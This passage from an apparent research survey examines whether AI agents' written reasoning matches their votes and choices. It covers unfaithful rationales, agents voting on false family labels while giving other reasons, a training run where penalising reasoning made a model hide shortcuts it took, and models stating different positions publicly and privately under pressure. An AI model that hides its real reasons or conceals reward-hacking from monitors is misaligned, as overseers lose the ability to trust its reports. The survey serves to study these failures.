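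The sample contains 144,356 decisions. When other agents could read the rationales, 27.2% of the drawn actions conflicted with the rationale, compared with 3.3% when the rationales were hidden. These figures pool several experiments, so they can't show that visibility caused the difference. Magistrali and Shani note that conflicts are especially likely when the probabilities are close to 50–50, and the agents with visible rationales may have faced more such decisions.

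The program discarded every rationale that conflicted with the drawn action. Where rationales were visible, the model then wrote a new one to fit the action in 11.0% of decisions, and another 16.2% were left with no rationale. The other agents therefore read only explanations that matched the actions, but about 13% of those explanations were replacements. An auditor of the final record would find excellent agreement and could easily miss that the program had enforced it.

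The same problem would arise in an election if researchers drew ballots from a model's probabilities, or asked for the vote and the explanation in separate sessions without telling the model how it had voted. Researchers couldn't tell from the overall result how much mismatch to expect. If 60% of voters always choose Julia and 40% always choose Kate, each voter's two draws will always agree, even though the overall vote is split. Researchers would need to repeat the vote with each voter to measure how consistently it chooses the same candidate.

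### From reasons to a decision

Wang's agents had more trouble reaching a decision that followed from their reasons. To study this step, Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5 play another 150 hands and write four lines before each move, giving its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to justify staying in, a rule for choosing a move, and its decision. The prompt supplied the rule from the earlier example, which was to raise if the estimate was more than five percentage points above the required chance, fold if it was below the required chance, and otherwise call.

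A simulator estimated the true chance of winning from 500 random deals and applied a similar rule. Haiku's move differed from the simulator's in 731 of the 1,928 decisions that Wang could read in full, and 653 of those 731 had enough information to look for a cause. Haiku's estimate was off by more than 15 percentage points in 37.8% of the 653, and its decision broke the rule it had just written in 33.4%. The remaining 28.8% were borderline.

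Haiku therefore broke its stated rule in 218 decisions, or 11.3% of the total. The real figure may be higher, because Wang looked for broken rules only where Haiku and the simulator disagreed. An agent can break its rule and still make the recommended move by luck.

On average, Haiku's estimate was 19 percentage points above the level at which the rule required a raise, so rounding can't explain most of these cases. In all but one of the 218 departures, Haiku was too cautious, calling, checking (passing without a bet) or folding when it should have raised. Wang attributes this to hedging, in which Haiku acts on a remark such as "a weak hand" instead of the numbers.

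The 99.5% figure partly reflects the design of the game. Raising is the boldest move, so when the rule requires a raise, an agent that breaks it can only err towards caution. The rule also requires a raise very often. When there is no bet to match, for example, it requires one at any estimated chance above 5%.

A follow-up experiment gives better support for the hedging explanation. Wang told some Haiku agents to apply the rule mechanically and not to comment on the quality of the hand. These agents broke the rule in 6.8% of decisions, versus 13.9% for agents without the instruction. Almost all the remaining departures were cautious, so the instruction reduced the tendency but didn't remove it.

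The problem also depends on the model. DeepSeek-Reasoner broke the rule in only 3.1% of the decisions Wang could read, and its mistakes came mostly from poor estimates.

It is less clear that Haiku failed to follow its own reasoning. The prompt made it write down a crude rule, and Haiku may have done so and then played the way it thought best. AI voters could do the same. A voter in PoliticalSim might repeat the economic criterion from its prompt and then pick a party for another reason. Its rationale would look like a faulty derivation, although the voter had never adopted the criterion.

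Supplying a rule doesn't ensure that an agent uses it. In Wang's main experiment, Haiku made the recommended move 54.6% of the time when its prompt contained a version of the rule and 61.0% when the prompt asked it to think step by step. Flash-Lite did worst with the rule, at 49.3%.

Political questions produce similar failures, but there is less evidence on how common they are. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) trains models to answer policy questions as particular people would. The models' arguments generally implied their answers, although some contained invented or illogical steps. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), which examines models' tendency to agree with users, describes a more obvious failure in which a model argues against an option in its reasoning, then picks it anyway.

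### Voting advice in Germany

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) tests on a large scale how a language model turns stated positions into a choice of party. The study used survey answers from 6,022 people who voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. Each person gave a position from 1 to 11 on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate change, and rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. Gemini 3 Flash received these answers and recommended a party for each person.

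The researchers compared its choices with those of a formula that measures how well a party fits a voter:

fit = −Σ w(i) × |x(i) − z(i)|

Here x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position according to a survey of experts, and w is the issue's importance to the voter. A perfect match scores zero. If a voter is at 9 on immigration, the party is at 7 and the importance is 5, the party loses ten points. The party with the highest total is the recommended one.

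Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70% of respondents. By this measure, Gemini's party fit the stated positions of just over half of respondents better than the party they had voted for, and it was a worse fit for about 12%. People have many reasons for voting beyond these three issues, so this doesn't mean that half of them voted against their own interests.

Gemini's departures from the formula systematically favored some parties over others. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of respondents, compared with 19% for the formula, and the left-wing party Die Linke to 2% instead of 5%. When it departed from the formula, it usually chose a party on the same side of politics. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with the center-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, and most of the recommendations Die Linke lost went to the center-left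 SPD.

Gemini had to rely on what it already knew about the parties, so these departures may not be mistakes in deriving the votes. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that Gemini may place the CDU/CSU closer to the center on immigration than the experts do, which would lead it to assign more voters who oppose immigration to the AfD. It may also have combined the issues differently, or favored a party that appears often in its training data. It could also have confused some respondents with one another, since it received them in batches of 20.

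Gemini returned a party for each respondent without a written reason, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could ask Gemini to write down each party's positions and its method for choosing before it recommends a party, much as Wang did with the poker agents. They could then apply that method to the positions Gemini wrote down and check whether the result matches its recommendation.

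### Ballots that the text disowns

A voter can also return a valid ballot and write that the choice doesn't reflect a preference. In Opper's *Which party has your vote?*, five models chose between the Democratic and Republican parties. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the Democrats but wrote that it had no political preferences. It called its choice a "structural placeholder" supplied only because the format required exactly one option, then described what voters like about each party.

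The poll counted Gemini's ballot like any other, so the published result was four votes to one for the Democrats instead of three to one. The other models defended their votes. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 supported the Democrats, citing healthcare and climate policy, while Grok 4.1 Fast supported the Republicans for their emphasis on economic freedom.

Gemini's text doesn't support the Republicans either, so coding it as a vote for the wrong party would be misleading. Coders need a separate category for rationales that support nobody. Otherwise they might record the text as supporting the Democrats, because it describes only that party as selected, and count the disowned ballot as a perfect match.

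The disclaimer may not fully explain the vote. The Democratic Party was option A, and a model that was only filling in the field could have taken the first option on the list. One reply can't settle the question, but reversing the order would test this. If Gemini then picked the Republicans, its account would look more credible, whereas picking the Democrats again would suggest a preference despite the disclaimer.

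Developers' policies could help explain such answers. Atkinson and Saproza describe OpenAI's 2024 statement that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, even on request. The models they tried usually recommended a party when pressed. When a ballot is compulsory, a model that has learned to stay neutral can name a party and disown the choice in the text.

An option to abstain, which MiniMax lacked in Oddbit's vote, would make these ballots easier to interpret. If a model names a candidate when it could have abstained, its claim that the format forced the choice is much weaker. For past elections, researchers can publish the result with and without the disowned ballots.

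### Arguments for both sides

Some rationales contradict themselves, whether or not they match the choice. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, looked for such contradictions in a version of the marshmallow test, in which agents could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. They checked 13,780 explanations from agents that gave up waiting to see whether each contained both a statement in favor of waiting and one in favor of taking the reward.

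About 1.25% of the explanations contained both. The rate was 0.43% in the quarter of explanations with the fewest reasoning words, such as "because", "if" and "however", and 1.89% in the quarter with the most. It didn't rise steadily in between, and the correlation was very weak (0.04, where 1 is a perfect relationship). Contradictions were also more common among agents that gave up late (2.8%) than among those that gave up early (0.8%).

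Bogdanov and colleagues conclude that more elaborate reasoning doesn't guarantee consistency. The data support that, but they don't show that reasoning causes contradictions. An agent that carefully weighs both options is more likely to mention the advantages of each. The search would also count a sentence such as "I should wait, but I'll eat it now" as a contradiction, though it clearly describes a conflict between judgment and action.

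A voter could write that Kate has the better plan and then vote for Julia because Julia is more likely to carry hers out. A coder who looked only for praise could match that rationale to a vote for either candidate. If the voter praised both and never said why it preferred one, the rationale would fit either vote. Coders should mark such rationales as undecided, even when the ballot names one of the praised candidates.

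## Did the stated reasons cause the vote?

A voter's stated reasons can affect its vote, but they often leave out something else that affected it. Two of the experiments below involve AI voters. One changed how the options appeared on the ballot, and the other changed the information about other agents in each agent's prompt. The remaining evidence comes from quiz questions and a simple game, so it shows how written reasoning can relate to a choice, but not how often AI voters give the wrong reasons.

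### Ballot format and list order

In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 repeat an experiment in which 180 students voted on which of 24 city projects in Zurich to fund with 60,000 Swiss francs. Each model cast 180 ballots on the same list of projects. Both models are now several generations old, so the effect sizes are mainly of historical interest.

To compare two rankings of the projects, the researchers used Kendall's tau:

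τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. At 0.8, the rankings put about 90% of the pairs of items in the same order.

The voters used four kinds of ballot: approving any number of projects, approving exactly five, spreading ten points, or ranking five. The students' overall rankings were similar whichever ballot they used, with an average tau of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. Some of LLaMA-2's inconsistency may come from poor arithmetic, since it often handed out more than ten points.

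The order of the list had a larger effect. When the researchers reversed it, LLaMA-2's new ranking had a tau of −0.2 with its old one, so the two rankings ordered about 60% of the project pairs differently. GPT-4's ranking changed less when the list was reversed, but some of its lowest-ranked projects rose when the researchers reversed only the ID numbers and left the projects in place. These changes are unlikely to be due to chance, because each model's ranking at a temperature of 1 had a tau above 0.8 with its rankings at 0.5 and 1.5.

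Yang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a project's position in the list and its final rank for either model, so an audit that checked only for a preference for the first option would have missed the effect.

The voters' explanations didn't reveal the effect of list order. Each agent gave a convincing reason for its ballot, and the researchers found the shift only by comparing the totals. A voter could accurately describe a bicycle lane's benefits even if it would have chosen a different project from a reordered list.

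Asking agents for reasons before they voted didn't bring their votes closer to the students' votes. Some agents had to write about how their interests would affect their choices before they saw any projects, so that they couldn't pick a project and then justify it. The overlap between an agent's ballot and the matching student's is the number of projects on both ballots divided by the number on either, so two voters who each pick five projects and share two score 2/8, or 0.25. GPT-4's average overlap stayed at about 0.30 with or without the reasoning, and LLaMA-2's went from 0.21 to 0.19, a difference that could be due to chance.

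This result is about predicting human votes, and a model's ballots can change without getting closer to those votes. But the agents' overall choices were also similar with and without the reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning added so little. In the published sample, the persona is a student from the Nord district with a strong preference for transport, and the agent repeats this description and says it would favor transport projects.

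### False family labels

Agents can also vote according to labels that have nothing to do with the candidates' merits. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tests this in a leader-election game with groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five model families, such as Gemma, GPT-OSS and Qwen. In each round, every agent votes and messages two others. A candidate needs three-quarters of the votes to win, and the group fails if nobody reaches that within 20 rounds. No agent gains anything from having a leader of its own family.

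The researchers ran the game with no family labels, with true labels and with false ones. Under false labels, a Qwen model's prompt might call it a GPT agent and mislabel the other agents too. They then looked for blocs, meaning sets of agents that tended to adopt the votes their contacts had sent them. They compared these blocs with the labels using a score that is about 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match exactly.

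| Labels in the prompts | Blocs compared with | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | True families | 0.02–0.08 |
| True | True families | 0.24–0.53 |
| False | False labels | 0.18–0.35 |
| False | True families | 0.04–0.18 |

The blocs followed the labels in the prompts much more closely than the models' true families. The top score in the last row comes from uneven groups of nine, where the shuffling rules gave every member of one true family the same false label. Blocs also formed when the researchers replaced the family names with colors such as teal and coral, so the models' reputations can't fully explain the blocs.

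This is strong evidence of causation because the researchers assigned the labels themselves. But the label didn't determine every vote, since the scores are well below 1 and most groups still elected someone. With 12 agents, 86% of groups with true labels chose a leader, compared with 99% of groups without labels. The groups with true labels took an average of 10.5 rounds, compared with 7.2 for those without.

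The agents rarely noticed that a label was false. When the researchers asked models with false labels which family they belonged to, the models repeated the label in 186 of 240 answers and named their true family in only 26. In the ninth-round sample, agent 7, a Qwen model labeled GPT, abandons a candidate labeled Qwen and explains, "As a fellow Gpt agent, supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence." The agent is wrong about its own family, but its explanation may still accurately describe why it switched.

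### Reasons in the trace and in the message

In this game, agents openly used the labels to persuade one another. In groups of 12, about 60% of messages named a model family or company when the labels were true, about 54% when they were false, and none when there were no labels. Agent 3, another Qwen model, had a Nemotron label. It criticized a rival for appealing to "lineage", then argued that as a Nemotron it offered a neutral alternative to GPT and Qwen, and voted for itself.

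Campaign messages don't establish the sender's own reasons. The traces from this game can't establish them either, because the published extracts stop after 350 characters, but some of the extracts show agents noting family labels as they count votes.

A second version of the game has fuller extracts. The agents try to answer a graduate-level science question, and the elected agent's answer becomes the group's answer. Each agent also writes one to three sentences of reasoning to accompany its vote. The label sometimes appears only in the trace, not in those sentences.

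Agent 1, a GPT-OSS model labeled as Gemma, works through a chemistry problem in its trace and then decides to vote for agent 4 because it "is also Gemma, similar to me". Agent 4 is really a Qwen model. In its short reasoning, agent 1 discusses only the chemistry, and in its message it asks whether anyone expects a different molecule. Anyone who read only those two texts would assume that agent 1 chose agent 4 for its chemistry.

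In another group, this time with true labels, agent 6 has the correct answer, B. It votes for agent 3, and the reason "Qwen models are usually reliable" again appears only in its trace. In the next round, agent 3 and another Qwen agent both send it answer C, and agent 6 adopts C. The group later elects agent 3 and answers wrongly. The researchers conclude that the label determined first agent 6's vote and then its answer. That is possible, but both messages also contained arguments for C, and agent 6 had received no messages in the previous round.

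Agents 1 and 6 may not have been hiding anything. The prompt told them to reason about the question but never asked why they chose their candidate, so a reader could easily mistake an explanation of the answer for an explanation of the vote. The researchers also selected these extracts and don't report how often traces and messages differ.

### Answers settled before the reasoning

A model may already lean towards an answer before it writes any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for this early leaning in the activations of five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, using four kinds of yes-or-no question. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

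They recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning began. They averaged these over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

w = average for "yes" − average for "no"

The result, w, is a direction in the space of activations. Each new question's score is how closely the model's activations pointed in this direction. The table shows the probability that a random question the model later answered "yes" scored higher than a random one it later answered "no". Guessing would give 0.5.

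| Task | Score, lowest to highest model |
| --- | --- |
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 |
| Judging social behavior | 0.99–1.00 |
| Judging whether a sports statement is plausible | 0.81–0.96 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 |

The answers were hardest to predict in logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most. Gemma 2 9B, for example, got 65.4% of those questions right without reasoning and 89.6% with it. Less of the answer was available in advance when the model had to work it out in writing.

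Being able to predict a model's answer before it begins to write doesn't show that its reasoning had no effect on the answer, since someone who knew the subject could also guess many of the answers in advance. Cox and colleagues therefore replaced the finished reasoning with an ellipsis and asked the model for its answer again. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed.

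They also added multiples of w to the activations while the model was writing. This often reversed the answer, more often than random changes of the same size did. The reasoning then went wrong in two main ways. Sometimes the model invented a fact that supported its new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". At other times, it stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

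When the facts stayed true but the answer changed, the edit must have affected the answer by some route other than the stated facts. The invented facts are harder to interpret because the edit continued throughout the reasoning. It may have led the model to write the false statement, which then led to the wrong answer, in which case the text did help cause the answer. Steering also had little effect on the one model in the study that had been trained to reason, so these results may not apply to newer voters.

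### Transplanted reasoning

For the opposite kind of evidence, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, gave gpt-oss-20b reasoning that belonged to a different decision. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a grid world. At each step, it wrote a reasoning trace and then moved left, right, up or down.

The researchers took the prompt from one decision, added the beginning of the reasoning trace from another decision in which the model had made a different move, and made the model choose immediately. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made from the prompt.

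The model may have been responding more to the trace's description of the grid than to its argument. A trace from another decision can describe a different position on the grid, where the best move may be different. The effect was already strong when the researchers transplanted only the first tenth of a trace, which may have done little more than describe the grid.

Another experiment avoids this problem by keeping the model's own trace and adding one sentence stating that its second-choice move is correct. The model always switched to that move if it had given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, the model switched 62.5% of the time. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed its preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

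Okcu and colleagues also tracked the model's preference by interrupting ordinary traces at many points and making it choose a move. In the first tenth of a trace, the move it would eventually make had an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four moves. By the last quarter, the average was 0.92. The preferred move typically changed about six times and then settled around halfway through the trace.

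In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify where the model stated a move in its trace. Its preference had nearly always settled before then, typically about 500 tokens earlier. A reader who looked for the reasons just before that statement would therefore often be reading text the model wrote after its choice had settled.

### How both can be true

A vote can be predictable before the voter writes its reasons and still depend on those reasons. As before, x is the prompt, r the reasons and v the vote. The probability of a vote is

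P(v|x) = Σ P(r|x) P(v|x,r)

where the sum runs over all the reasons the voter might write. Suppose a voter writes reasons favoring Julia 95% of the time and reasons favoring Kate 5% of the time, and then votes for the candidate its reasons favor 90% of the time. Its probability of voting for Julia is

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

Anyone who knew this could predict the vote fairly well from the prompt alone, because the voter's reasons are predictable. But if researchers replaced those reasons with ones favoring Kate, the voter's probability of voting for Julia would fall to 10%.

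When Cox and colleagues removed the reasoning from questions about anachronisms, the models' answers rarely changed. But when they replaced it with misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers. The models could therefore answer without any reasoning, but often followed it when it was there.

The difficulty of the choice probably matters too. A model can often spot an anachronism straight away, but it has to work out a route through a grid. AgentElect's voters may have faced both kinds of choice. Jack and Emma announced selfish plans, so the voters may have been ready to reject them as soon as they read the platforms. Julia and Kate were much closer, so the written comparison had more chance to affect the result. Researchers could test this by adding Noah's reasoning to Luke's prompt, cut off just before Noah chooses Kate. If Luke then voted for Kate, the reasoning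 would have been enough to change the vote.

A transplant would show how the reasoning affected the vote, but not where the reasoning came from. For example, seeing Julia first might lead a voter to write more about her quota plan, and that longer discussion might lead it to vote for her. The quota plan would then be a real cause of the vote, but so would the order of the list, which the rationale doesn't mention. Reordering the list would reveal that omitted influence.

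### Training voters to admit what influenced them

Developers can train a model to mention more of these influences. Hase and Potts turn their prediction test into a training method. The model answers a question that includes a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to acknowledge the cue, with up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the successful version and less likely to produce the original.

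This worked well for the cues. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model initially detected 12% of the answers that a cue had changed. After training, it detected 87%, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the answers that the cue hadn't changed. Detection also improved for kinds of cue that weren't used in training. Asking for complete or faithful reasoning helped much less.

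In one example, gpt-oss-120b had to say whether it was wrong for a woman to eat the last donut when her husband had been saving it. The prompt added that the user thought it wasn't. Before training, the model mentioned this opinion in passing but justified answering no by calling the offense minor. After training, it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally say yes, but would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". It still answered no, but a reader could now tell that the user's opinion had determined the answer.

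The training may have changed how the model decides as well as how it explains itself. The trained model works out one answer in writing and then openly defers to the user, and the untrained model may never have done anything similar. This wouldn't matter for predicting the trained model's next vote, but the trained model's explanations wouldn't necessarily reveal why the untrained model voted as it did.

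Hase and Potts also tested changes to the question itself, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance. Training made the explanations only slightly more useful for predicting the model's choices after these changes, improving predictions by about two percentage points. On two of the four tasks, the improvement came entirely from the model's answers becoming easier to predict. The benefits of training on cues didn't carry over to these broader changes.

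A poll is a kind of cue, and removing it changed many votes in PoliticalSim. This sort of training might teach a voter to admit that the poll influenced it. New candidates or different platforms are more like the broader changes, so the voter's rationale might be of little help in predicting its next vote.

The method also worked poorly for cues that argued against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the combined detection score rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favored an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that argued against one. A trained voter might therefore admit that an endorsement led it to choose Julia but fail to mention that an attack led it to reject Kate.

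### Penalizing the reasoning

Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage with the detailed results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

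By the end of the run, words associated with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, but features that suggest shortcuts had become 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the reasoning alone would have concluded that the model was behaving better.

If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the silent ones became about four times as common:

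1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was still of some use. The run was small and wasn't part of any released model. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline.

A developer could make the same mistake with AI voters. To make them focus on the candidates' platforms, it might penalize every rationale that cites a poll or a candidate's place on the list. The voters could then learn to stop mentioning the poll while still following it.

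## Do agents say one thing in public and vote another way in private?

Agents sometimes take one position in front of others and a different one when they are told that nobody else will see the answer. The gap depends heavily on the model and on whether agreeing in public brings a benefit. Most of the evidence comes from simulated committees and group problem-solving, where no ballot decides the outcome. The Hierarchical Game does hold elections, and its voters often broke private deals about how they would vote.

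### Off-the-record answers

In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents discuss a decision for five rounds. The three scenarios involve a coalition of environmental groups considering whether to endorse a climate bill, a committee considering a promotion, and two scientists deciding whether to submit a paper now or run more experiments. Both agents in a pair run on the same model, but one plays a junior figure and the other a more senior one who leans the opposite way.

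At each turn, the program asks the agent for an off-the-record response and tells the agent that no other participant will see it. The program then asks for a public statement in a separate request and adds only that statement to the conversation. Both answers begin with a fixed label, such as ENDORSE or DO NOT ENDORSE, and the program compares the two labels.

The researchers ran each scenario with five backgrounds. One added nothing to the roles. Two gave the junior agent a reason to agree with the senior one, either because the senior agent had helped it or because it would depend on the senior agent later. For example, the junior scientist learns that its coauthor will lead its tenure committee. The other two gave the junior agent more reason to keep to its own side. With ten models and five repeats of each combination, this made 750 conversations.

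The junior agent's public and private positions differed in 2.8% of turns with no added background. The figure rose to 39.9% when the background made agreement useful and fell to 0.5% when it supported the agent's own side. Extra detail in the prompt therefore doesn't produce a gap by itself. The senior agent's positions differed in less than 3% of turns in all conditions.

The average hides large differences between models. The table shows how often the junior agent's public and private positions differed, and how often each matched the senior agent's public position when the junior agent would later depend on the senior agent.

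| Model | Gap, past favor | Gap, future dependence | Agreed in public, future dependence | Agreed in private, future dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.3% | 9.3% | 36.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13.3% | 12.0% | 33.3% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 20.0% | 21.3% | 10.7% | 26.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 25.3% | 9.3% | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 37.3% | 8.0% | 33.3% | 25.3% |
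| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30.7% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| GLM-5 | 82.7% | 53.3% | 78.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 4 | 85.3% | 70.7% | 77.3% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 90.7% | 97.3% | 6.7% |

A model with a small gap between its public and private answers may still have given way to the pressure. With no added background, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the senior agent in 1.3% of turns, both in public and in private. When it depended on the senior agent, it agreed in 36.0% of public answers and 26.7% of private ones, so the pressure changed many of its private answers too. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had no gap in this condition because it gave way equally often in public and in private.

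DeepSeek's gap ran mostly in the opposite direction, with more agreement in private than in public. In one off-the-record response, DeepSeek cited the senior scientist's influence on tenure and wrote that "my actual view is to delay". The private answer is not always the principled one. A Grok 4 agent stressed formal criteria in public, then wrote that "privately I support the promotion out of gratitude".

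Chance could explain some of the smaller gaps, because the public and private answers come from separate requests. Two answers with the same underlying probabilities differ at most half the time, so the gaps of 53% and above must reflect a real difference between the two settings. Claude's gap of 9.3% is only seven turns out of 75. In the future-dependence condition, Claude agreed in public and disagreed in private in all seven, but these turns could have come from as few as two conversations.

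### What a private answer shows

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues warn that an off-the-record response is another output written for a different audience, and gives no privileged access to what a model believes. A model may have learned from human writing that confidential notes contain doubts and confessions, and may produce them when the prompt promises confidentiality.

The prompts also provide much of the private position. The policy director in the climate scenario is told that, judging purely on policy design, "your inclination would be to delay endorsement". The manager on the promotion committee gets a similar sentence. One background for the climate scenario describes an earlier campaign in which the director's organization had private reservations, supported the chair in public and later received funding. An agent that hides its reservations and supports the chair may just be following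 that example.

This can't fully explain the gaps, because the paper scenario produced the largest ones overall even though the junior scientist's prompt doesn't state a private inclination. The prompt describes someone who weighs the advantages of publishing quickly against the need for strong evidence.

Some agents explained why their public and private positions differed. A Claude Opus 4.6 agent wrote that it backed the bill in public "because withholding risked coalition funding". From the second round on, an agent can read its own earlier public statements but not its earlier private ones, so explanations like this are partly interpretations of a transcript. The comparison between backgrounds is stronger evidence because it doesn't rely on the agents' explanations. When the researchers added a benefit from agreeing, the public answers changed.

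These agents made recommendations that were recorded but not counted as votes. In an election with a secret ballot, the ballot would be the private answer. An agent might praise the chair's candidate in the debate and then vote against her, but an experiment would have to test that directly.

### Inside a model that gives in

Researchers can also look for disagreement in a model's activations instead of asking the model about it. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) does this with factual questions that depend on an unstated link. For example, to name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia, a model has to identify Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions, before it can answer Madrid. The model first answers alone, then answers again after three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome.

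If the model switches to Rome, the researchers check whether its activations still represent Spain. They use the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words the activity in a middle layer pushes the model towards. They measure how often the missing word ranks among the top 100 in a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens, then subtract the same figure for an unrelated word. A score of 0 means the missing word reached the top 100 no more often than the unrelated one, and the maximum score is 1.

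In a follow-up test, the researchers hid the model's first answer from it before asking again.

| Model | Gave in | Score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score, first answer hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

The scores cover only agents that gave in. Hardly any gave in on questions about capitals, so the results come mainly from similar questions about birthplaces and universities.

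A positive score shows that the model was still representing a fact that leads to its original answer, but the model may not have believed that answer. Someone who has decided to say Rome may still think of Spain on hearing the question. In the hidden-answer test, the model could work out the missing fact from the question without seeing its earlier answer, which supports this reading. On average, agents that gave in also represented the fact behind their peers' answer, such as Italy, so the activations aren't evidence of a single hidden opinion.

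A low score is even harder to interpret, because the score can fall when nobody has tried to persuade the agents. In a control test, a coordinator ordered agents to give the wrong answer whatever they believed. Nearly all complied, and the score fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less for the other models. Llama's score of 0.03 therefore can't show that its agents changed their minds.

Ni and Zou also tested whether the retained fact could still affect the answer. They pushed the activations towards the missing word and checked whether the original answer returned. For Qwen3.5-4B, it returned in up to 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they used an unrelated word. The effect was weaker in the larger Qwen model (19% against 9%) and absent in Gemma and Llama, so only the smaller Qwen model provides fairly clear evidence that the original answer could still be recovered.

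Reading activations wasn't a better way to count votes, either. When three copies of each model debated freely, the answers their activations favored in the first round were slightly less accurate than the answers they stated. Votes in an election would be even harder to read from activations, because a choice between Julia and Kate rarely depends on one missing fact.

In the hidden-answer test, Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when its first answer was visible and on 89% when it was hidden. An AgentElect voter may likewise resist a majority much better when the memories in its prompt include its own earlier vote.

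### Majorities that don't exist

A group can also move towards a position that few of its members chose alone. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 480 workplace decisions, such as whether a bank should approve an unusual transfer. Four agents each chose whether to go ahead, block the case or send it for review. They first decided alone, then decided again after reading comments attributed to colleagues. These comments hinted at a particular wrong option without reporting a vote.

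Two other conditions used neutral comments or explicit recommendations for the wrong option. The researchers supplied all the comments in advance, so the apparent majority was fictional. The table shows the share of correct decisions for five of the models.

| Model | Alone | Neutral comments | Hints | Claimed votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 78.7% | 74.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
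| Mistral-Small-24B | 80.1% | 81.1% | 57.9% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 73.1% | 77.1% | 42.1% | 49.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.0% | 72.8% | 29.2% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 57.2% | 59.8% | 34.6% |

Hints reduced accuracy more than claimed votes did in six of the nine models. For Llama, though, neutral comments reduced accuracy slightly more than hints did. Any additional text may have lowered its accuracy, so its losses under hints aren't good evidence of social influence.

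These shifts could easily reverse a group's decision. Sheshanarayana and colleagues counted the cases in which at least three of the four agents answered correctly alone but at most one did after seeing the comments, so that the group's vote would have changed from the correct option to a wrong one. This happened in 9.8% of cases for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 47.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

The agents also estimated how their colleagues had privately decided. Depending on the model, between 56% and 77% of these estimates were wrong, which is unsurprising because the agents had only misleading comments to go on. Models that misjudged the group more often were not consistently more likely to follow it. Gemini-3.5-Flash misjudged its colleagues most often (77%) but abandoned a correct answer for the suggested wrong one in only 11% of cases, while Qwen-2.5-7B misjudged them least often (56%) but abandoned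 a correct answer in 42% of cases.

When the researchers revealed the agents' real private decisions, the agents recovered between 62% and 100% of the correct answers they had lost, depending on the model. They could have done this either by going back to their own judgment or by following the majority, since most of their colleagues had been right.

### Withheld dissent

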